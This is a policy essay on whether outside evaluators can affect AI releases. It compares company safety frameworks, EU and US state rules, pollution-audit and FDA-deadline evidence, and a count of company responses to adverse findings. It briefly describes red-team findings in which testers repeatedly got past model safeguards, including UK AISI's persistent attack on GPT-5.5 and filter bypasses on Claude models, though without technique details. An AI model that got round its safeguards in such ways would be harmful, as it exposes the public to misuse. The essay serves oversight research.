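No published agreement gives the evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI a say in release decisions. That power would have to come from a company's own safety framework or from the law. The table covers five questions about the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the European Union's code of practice, state laws in California, Illinois and New York, and the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026.

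| Rule | Must an outsider test the model? | Who chooses the outsider? | Before release? | Can an adverse finding stop the release? | Who enforces the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Only "when available and feasible" | OpenAI | Not always | If OpenAI's leadership agrees | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | "As appropriate"; outside review of risk reports in narrow cases | Anthropic; its trust approves reviewers | Not always | If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer agree | Anthropic |
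| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "As appropriate" | Google | Not always | If Google's internal bodies agree | Google |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | Yes | If the developer judges the risk unacceptable | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer | – | No | Attorney general |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | – | No | State agencies, which oversee evaluators |
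| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | Auditor must be independent | Not tied to releases | No | The state |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | The developer | – | No | Attorney general |
| White House Accord | Promised | The company | Not specified | No | Nobody |

None of these rules gives an outside evaluator a veto. The EU code comes closest, because it usually requires an outside test and is backed by a regulator. Most of the rules leave open who pays for outside evaluation, so developers or donors usually pay.

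### Who decides inside the companies

The qualified wording on outside tests in all three company frameworks lets a developer skip them without breaking its own policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at its High capability level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, this condition also applies during development. An internal group of safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that "their guidance goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". The leadership can therefore overrule both the safety group and an outside evaluator.

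OpenAI has since offered more external evaluation than its framework requires. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess its safety arguments, main safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. Some assessments could take weeks or months, but evaluators have to agree on the scope with OpenAI first. A month earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. The new version could turn the September offer into a commitment.

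Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal governance bodies.

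The nonprofit SaferAI has compared companies' safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to immature science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

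These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to. They also predate February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy, adding outside review of its risk reports and removing its strongest promise about pausing.

### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review of a report that covers a "highly capable" model if the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

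Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete report and may criticise both its conclusions and Anthropic's redactions. They must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish.

The rules on timing are much weaker. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. Even if it does, the reports follow their own schedule and don't accompany each launch.

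The comments can come months after the date they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

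On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". METR's review may have influenced this judgement, since Anthropic had the right to redact it and so presumably saw the text before publication. But Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it might meet the threshold imminently, and evidence apart from METR's review also suggested that it would.

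It is unclear whether the announcement makes outside review compulsory. Review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company before any of its models triggers the review. The sensible reading is that the next risk report should get a full review anyway, because the threshold exists to give early warning.

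### Clauses that refer to rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported. To use this option, OpenAI has to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

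Anthropic's change went further. Its first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic released four more versions by July, and none restored it.

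Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it loses its lead.
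- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match their level of protection before it proceeds.

Both companies' clauses assume that a pause by one developer may not make anyone safer. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. An attacker refused by one model can also try another. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company as giving another reason, that policy had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth". The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

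These are good reasons not to promise a pause under all circumstances, but they are also convenient for the company, which would lose sales by waiting and decides for itself whether waiting would be pointless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, though he credits the company with admitting the change in advance. He also asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if several companies measure their risk against one another.

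The objection applies to the two clauses in different ways. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cites, so two developers with the same clause could not undercut each other in turn. The danger comes from a third developer with no such rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a careless rival releases a comparable model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could then argue that lowering its figure to 80% adds little risk, since attackers will use the other model. A developer that had been matching OpenAI could cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards. The least careful company would then set the standard for everyone, even though nobody else had gone below it.

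Anthropic's commitments also fail if two developers reach the dangerous capability in the same month, both with weak safeguards. The first commitment does not apply because neither developer is clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because neither has strong evidence that the other is safe. Both may launch, although both would have preferred a joint delay.

If an outside evaluator such as METR worked inside both companies and published its conclusions about each, both would have the evidence that Anthropic's second commitment requires, without seeing each other's secrets. This may be a more realistic role for evaluators than a veto, because it would remove one of the main reasons for not waiting.

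Anthropic's policy also makes it harder to justify risky decisions by pointing to competitors. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed despite high risk across the industry, the board and the trust must both approve the decision, and the company must explain the comparison in its report. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company remains free to pause when no rule requires it. Its halt to general releases in November was one such pause.

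### The European code

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. It requires independent outside evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk the code covers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

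A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The first exception makes sense for minor updates, though the developer makes the comparison itself. The second could apply fairly often, because few people do this work. A company in a hurry might search half-heartedly, and the requirement to search early is the main protection against that. Few published testing windows have been as long as the code's 20 business days.

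Under the code, a developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by the criteria in its own framework. An adverse finding can therefore stop a release in principle, but the criteria are often too vague to determine whether it should. Every company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

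Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, have a model evaluated, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, but if it later learns that a company ignored an outside warning, it can act on that, a power UK AISI lacks.

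### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and they can meet this requirement by reporting that none were.

The law's main effect is to make a company's own promises enforceable. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's framework, though they note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. A company that promises four weeks of outside testing could be fined for launching after three, while a promise to test "when available and feasible" is almost impossible to break.

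OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU code. The company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Keeping two documents is reasonable because the laws' requirements differ, but it could leave the more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce, depending on how a court reads the law.

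New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two other California laws cover evaluators. SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to hire a designated organisation. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws might still matter later, because a future law requiring testing could rely on evaluators the state had already vetted.

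Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to have independent, qualified professionals audit their catastrophic-risk assessments every year. Because leading developers now release new models every month or two, auditors will see most models only after release. A yearly audit could still show that a company routinely ignores findings, which no single pre-release test would reveal.

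The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also act under much older laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

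The case concerns how OpenAI contained its models during tests, so it won't directly settle what a company owes the public before a launch. But what OpenAI knew is central to the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. If that argument succeeds, a written warning from an outside evaluator could become strong evidence against a company that launched anyway.

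Liability might lead a company's lawyers to insist that executives take each finding seriously and record their reasons. It might also lead them to advise commissioning fewer tests or asking for vaguer reports, so that the company can't be accused of ignoring a warning. Compulsory testing would largely prevent this avoidance, which is a good argument for combining liability with a duty to test.

### The White House Accord

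The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the Accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord seems to have had some effect, since ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements with outside assessors. However, Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the Accord, and California filed its lawsuit on the day of the announcement. The Accord probably added to the pressure and gave OpenAI a convenient public reason to sign, but OpenAI might well have signed without it.

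A promise to hire an external auditor is easier to keep than a promise to act on the audit. The Accord does not say what a company should do if the auditor thinks a model is unsafe.

### An adverse finding ten days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model worldwide in mid-December 2026. Its own tests show that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Ten days before the launch, an outside evaluator finds an attack that repeatedly gets past the model's filters and produces detailed answers they should have blocked.

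Under OpenAI's framework, the model could not launch until safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The Safety Advisory Group would review the finding and might recommend a delay. OpenAI's leadership could accept that advice, or keep the launch date if it decided that a new filter and closer account monitoring were enough. The framework doesn't require the evaluator to confirm that the new filter works.

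Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against such weapons at least as robust as the first version of its current filters, whatever its rivals do. Staff would have to check whether the filters still met that baseline despite the bypass. If they didn't, Anthropic should repair them, although the policy lets it depart from practices it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. If an outside review of the risk report started that day, the reviewer's comments would be due 20 days after the launch.

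Google DeepMind's internal bodies would make a similar judgement under its framework.

The EU code would require the developer to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable and, if it was not, to reduce it before launching in Europe. The developer would also have to describe the outside evaluation in its report to the Commission's AI Office. It could launch in the US first and repair the filters before the European launch, but that would protect few people because an attacker anywhere might reach the American version.

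SB 53 would not require a delay, but the developer would have to follow its own framework, summarise its risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders were involved. SB 813 and AB 1405 would impose no duty on the developer. Neither would the Illinois audit or the RAISE Act, which would not yet have taken effect. Executive Order 14409 makes government testing voluntary and covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The Accord would leave the decision entirely to the developer.

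The possible fines also differ greatly. In the earlier invented example about testing windows, each week of delay cost a company $100 million. The maximum fine for one violation under SB 53 would equal the cost of less than two hours of delay. If the company had annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, the cost of 15 weeks of delay. A one-in-ten chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $150 million, slightly more than the cost of a ten-day delay. The European rules could therefore change the decision of a company that thought only about money, if it believed the Commission would enforce them.

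Without that belief, the developer could probably satisfy all of these rules and still launch on schedule. It would add a filter against this attack, test it for a few days, record its judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable, and mention in its launch report that outsiders had tested the model. SB 53 requires the developer to summarise its own assessment, but not to include the evaluator's opinion of the filter. Customers might never learn that the evaluator had disagreed unless its contract allowed it to publish.

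## Pollution audits and drug-review deadlines

In most AI releases, the developer chooses its evaluators and sets the launch date. There have been too few releases to measure how much this affects the evaluators' work, but researchers have measured similar effects in two other industries. An experiment in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. In the United States, researchers examined whether drug-approval decisions made just before a deadline turned out worse than others.

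### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, despite safeguards that seemed strong. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a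 proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

### What happened when plants could no longer choose

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

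- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

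Late in the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Their results differed from the original audits especially clearly for dust from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors chosen by the plants reported 93% of plants as within the limit, most of them only just below it, while the colleges found 59% above it.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, paid from the pool |
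|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned to than at plants under the old system. So the new system probably did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

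About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because honest reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

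The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect. The fall in actual pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and recheckers might eventually have colluded.

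### How far AI evaluation resembles a pollution audit

Certificates and compulsory rotation did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants still chose and paid them. California's new system for designating AI evaluators has a similar gap, because it checks their qualifications but lets developers choose among them. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as another precedent. A bank whose securities did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

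However, METR risks losing access to unreleased models rather than a fee, and paying it from a central pool would not remove that risk. The equivalent reform would let a third party decide which evaluators get access, and for how long.

Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented readings, but there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. Pressure is more likely to affect what AI evaluators study and how bluntly they write, as METR and Redwood acknowledged about their report on the Hugging Face attack. Rechecking results, which can expose false numbers, would not reveal questions the evaluators never asked.

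Rechecks worked in Gujarat because everyone agreed on what to measure and how, and the law set a limit. AI evaluation mostly lacks both. UK AISI and OpenAI ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders for unauthorised attacks because they used different tests, which can happen even when both are honest. One advantage of AI evaluation is that a developer can preserve a checkpoint exactly, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If two teams run the same test on the same checkpoint with the same settings, a large difference in their results should be easier to explain.

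Pollution audits in Gujarat differ most from AI evaluations in what happens after the report. The Gujarat regulator could shut a plant down, but most findings about AI models go to a company that may decide to do nothing. Paying and assigning evaluators independently would probably make them more candid, but on its own it might change few releases.

### Deadlines at the American drug regulator

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund these reviews, and the FDA has agreed to deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains that Congress revised the law in 1997, cutting the time for a standard review to ten months and keeping six months for priority drugs. Critics had warned that the fees would make the agency too dependent on the companies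 it regulates.

The FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs by set deadlines, though no law requires it to meet them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe. It used the approval times of drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines were introduced, approvals clustered in the weeks just before each deadline. The researchers compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

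| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high |
| A "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high |

Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

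FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the journal, arguing that the data contained errors. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by the main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other co-authors returned to the question in the *American Journal of Political Science* and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

A separate group, Downing and colleagues, studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (*JAMA*, 2017). Safety problems after approval were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Fast review alone therefore does not explain the safety problems, probably because simple cases go through quickly.

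KFF Health News reports that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems than those that got additional time. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and difficult drugs may take up all the available time and also be more dangerous. But if that fully explained the problems, drugs approved after the deadline should have done at least as badly, since they took even longer. The deadlines therefore probably did some harm, though it is hard to say how much.

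The deadlines also did a lot of good by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. If these figures are roughly right, the deadlines were worth having even though they led to some bad approvals.

### How far a launch date resembles a drug deadline

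The FDA has legal authority, a large professional staff and months to review each drug, but it still seems to have made worse decisions near the deadline. AI evaluators often have about a week, so launch dates probably affect their work too.

The effect would take a different form, however, because AI evaluators don't decide whether a model is released. An FDA reviewer has to reach a decision, and the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. An AI evaluator can report that it has reached no conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer can still sell the model. The developer's own executives and safety staff are in the FDA reviewer's position, since they have to decide whether the evidence is good enough by a date their company has chosen. The drug studies are therefore better evidence about developers' decisions than about evaluators' reports.

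The closest parallel in AI policy is Executive Order 14409, which gives US officials up to 30 days with a new model. Like the drug deadlines, this limits the tester's time. But unlike a drug company awaiting an FDA decision, an AI developer doesn't have to wait if officials need longer.

The drug studies would be hard to repeat for AI. Drugs stay on the market for years, and doctors report side effects to a regulator that can require warnings. There are far fewer frontier models, developers replace them within months, and there is no standard record of the harm each has caused.

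### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels of the time, this was $10 million to $50 million for each top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them, partly to ease antitrust concerns about rivals pooling their money.

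Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make such a fund compulsory. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A voluntary fund would be easier to start, but a company that disliked the findings could stop paying.

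Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model, because there is so little evidence about the alternatives, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, since it loses money if the estimate is too low.

The Gujarat results support a common fund, but the drug fees show a risk, because they came with review deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues use those fees as a model because companies pay for the review without making the decision. AI companies negotiating the size of a fund could also ask for shorter tests in return for paying, so the law that creates the fund should keep testing times out of those negotiations.

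A more basic objection is that the fund would secure evaluators' income but not their access to the models, which the companies would still control. An evaluator can do little without that access, even with a guaranteed income. The fund would do the most for commercial evaluators that need repeat business, and much less for METR. To help METR, the law would also have to require developers to give access to whichever evaluator the fund selects.

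### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Under the plan by Kalkar and colleagues, qualified evaluators would submit proposals for each job and an independent committee would choose among them. A developer could object if it documented an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. Koivula and Tlaie also propose that evaluators who work with a single company be rotated after a set period.

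There may be very few AI evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same standard measurements. Only a few groups can test a frontier model for deception or for help with biological weapons, and their skills differ. A committee that assigned these groups at random might send a team with the wrong skills. Matching skills carefully could avoid this, but the committee might then pick the same evaluator the developer would have chosen.

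Rotation also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time. It probably does for anyone who has to understand a developer's training methods and monitoring systems.

A modest version could start sooner. Developers could keep the evaluators they already work with, while an independent body assigns one more for each major model. Developers could then no longer avoid a critical evaluator by not inviting it, and the evaluators they chose would know that another evaluator was examining the same model. As more groups gained the necessary skills, the independent body could take over more of the assignments.

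### Repeating some of the tests

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. A plant could still have bribed an auditor it had not chosen if there had been no rechecks, and an auditor would still have profited from a reputation for leniency if assignment had not been independent. A common fund for AI evaluators without rechecks might therefore achieve much less than the Gujarat experiment did.

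Rechecking one reading in five was enough there partly because auditors visited many plants. An auditor with ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, has about an 89% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that tests three models a year has about a 49% chance. AI evaluation would therefore need a higher recheck rate, and the rechecks should include developers' own tests, because companies rely on those most.

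But, as the Astra results showed, two AI tests may disagree for reasons unrelated to the evaluators' honesty. If evaluators' pay depended on matching the recheck, they would have a reason to choose conventional tests over new methods that might find something others had missed. Rechecks would also take time from the few people who can do the original work.

A narrow recheck reduces these problems. A second team could rerun some of the tests on the saved checkpoint, or rescore a random sample of the original transcripts. That would catch errors and invented results without requiring two evaluators to agree about how dangerous a model is. A broader disagreement should lead to further tests rather than a pay cut.

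### Guaranteeing a minimum testing time

A minimum evaluation period, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, would stop developers from squeezing the work into a few days. But it could become a deadline. If every developer planned to launch on the twenty-first day, evaluators would still have to finish by a fixed date, and a serious problem found on the nineteenth would leave too little time for a careful repair. The drug studies suggest that decisions can go wrong near a deadline even when reviewers have had months.

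Kalkar and colleagues propose a more flexible approach. The evaluator would write a plan stating what it wants to find out, what access it needs and for how long, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. But an overcautious evaluator could ask for too much time, and the oversight body might not know enough to refuse.

A minimum review time for major new models could be combined with a right for evaluators to take more time when the developer changes something. The FDA can extend its own deadline by three months if a company submits major new information late in a review. A comparable rule for AI would have given METR extra days after OpenAI's late warning of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

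Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. An evaluator who runs out of time should be able to return the same result.

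## How companies responded to 211 adverse findings

The Claude and GPT releases left unusually full records, so they may not be typical. On 18 November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a much broader count by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, covering three and a half years of outside evaluations. By their criteria, companies had publicly documented an adequate response to only 25 of 179 findings that posed a significant risk. The count is good evidence that the public record is thin, but much weaker evidence that companies ignored the other 154 findings.

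### From 449 reports to 179 findings

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed them down in two steps.

The researchers first picked out the adverse findings. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern a model or developer that the researchers could identify, and point to a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Using those frameworks makes it harder for companies to object that the researchers chose an unfair standard. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

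| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse | 211 | 18.8% |
| Adverse and a significant risk | 179 | 84.8% |
| No specific and proportionate documented response | 154 | 86.0% |

A response counted only if the company took a specific and proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and attribute it explicitly. A general promise to keep improving would not count, nor would an unannounced repair.

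The researchers also looked for effects on policy and found some documented uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case. The export controls on Fable 5 are an obvious candidate for that case, but they followed a report from Amazon, which doesn't fit well into any of the study's three groups of evaluators.

Careful readers could disagree about whether a response is specific or proportionate, and the study's abstract doesn't report how often the coders agreed. Still, it would take many mistakes to change the overall picture. If the researchers had overlooked adequate responses to 20 of the 154 findings, the share without an adequate response would still be 75%. It would fall below half only if they had overlooked at least 65.

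### Applying the definition to two findings

UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 illustrates the definition, though the researchers may have coded it differently. The institute's specialists used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that kept applying their attack pattern even after the safeguards had blocked a request. The finding counts as adverse because it is empirical, concerns a named model and involves hacking, which OpenAI's framework covers. It is probably also a significant risk, because the same pattern worked across the requests OpenAI had supplied.

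Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity attacks of this kind. The repair would count as a documented response if OpenAI described it in enough detail. But UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. The study's 25 documented responses may include other repairs that no independent evaluator has checked.

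The result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched. OpenAI's May playbook on outside evaluations discussed this attack but did not mention a fix, so a coder who had read only the playbook would have recorded no response.

The second example is from November 2024, when the American and British institutes reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When testers tried to get past its safeguards, the model gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. An Anthropic spokesperson welcomed the partnership and called outside testing critical but mentioned no fix, so judging by that statement alone, Anthropic did not respond to the finding.

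However, the American institute noted that the result was consistent with existing research on the weaknesses of AI systems, so Anthropic may have seen it as a known problem with no quick fix. Anthropic has since built stronger filters. Even if the finding contributed to them, the study could count them as a response only if Anthropic had said so.

### What the missing responses could mean

Companies may fix many faults without announcing the repair or crediting the evaluator. In the study, 14% of findings had a documented response. This figure is the share of findings that companies fixed multiplied by the share of those fixes that they published and credited. It would be 14% if companies fixed half of the findings and published and credited 28% of the fixes, or if they fixed a fifth and published and credited 70%. The study's data are consistent with both cases, so they do not show how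 many faults companies fixed.

Companies can have good reasons not to publish. A detailed description of a fix may help attackers work out the original weakness. Credit is hard to assign when a company's own staff had already found the same fault, as with Claude Opus 4. Lawyers may also worry that a public acknowledgement could be used in court.

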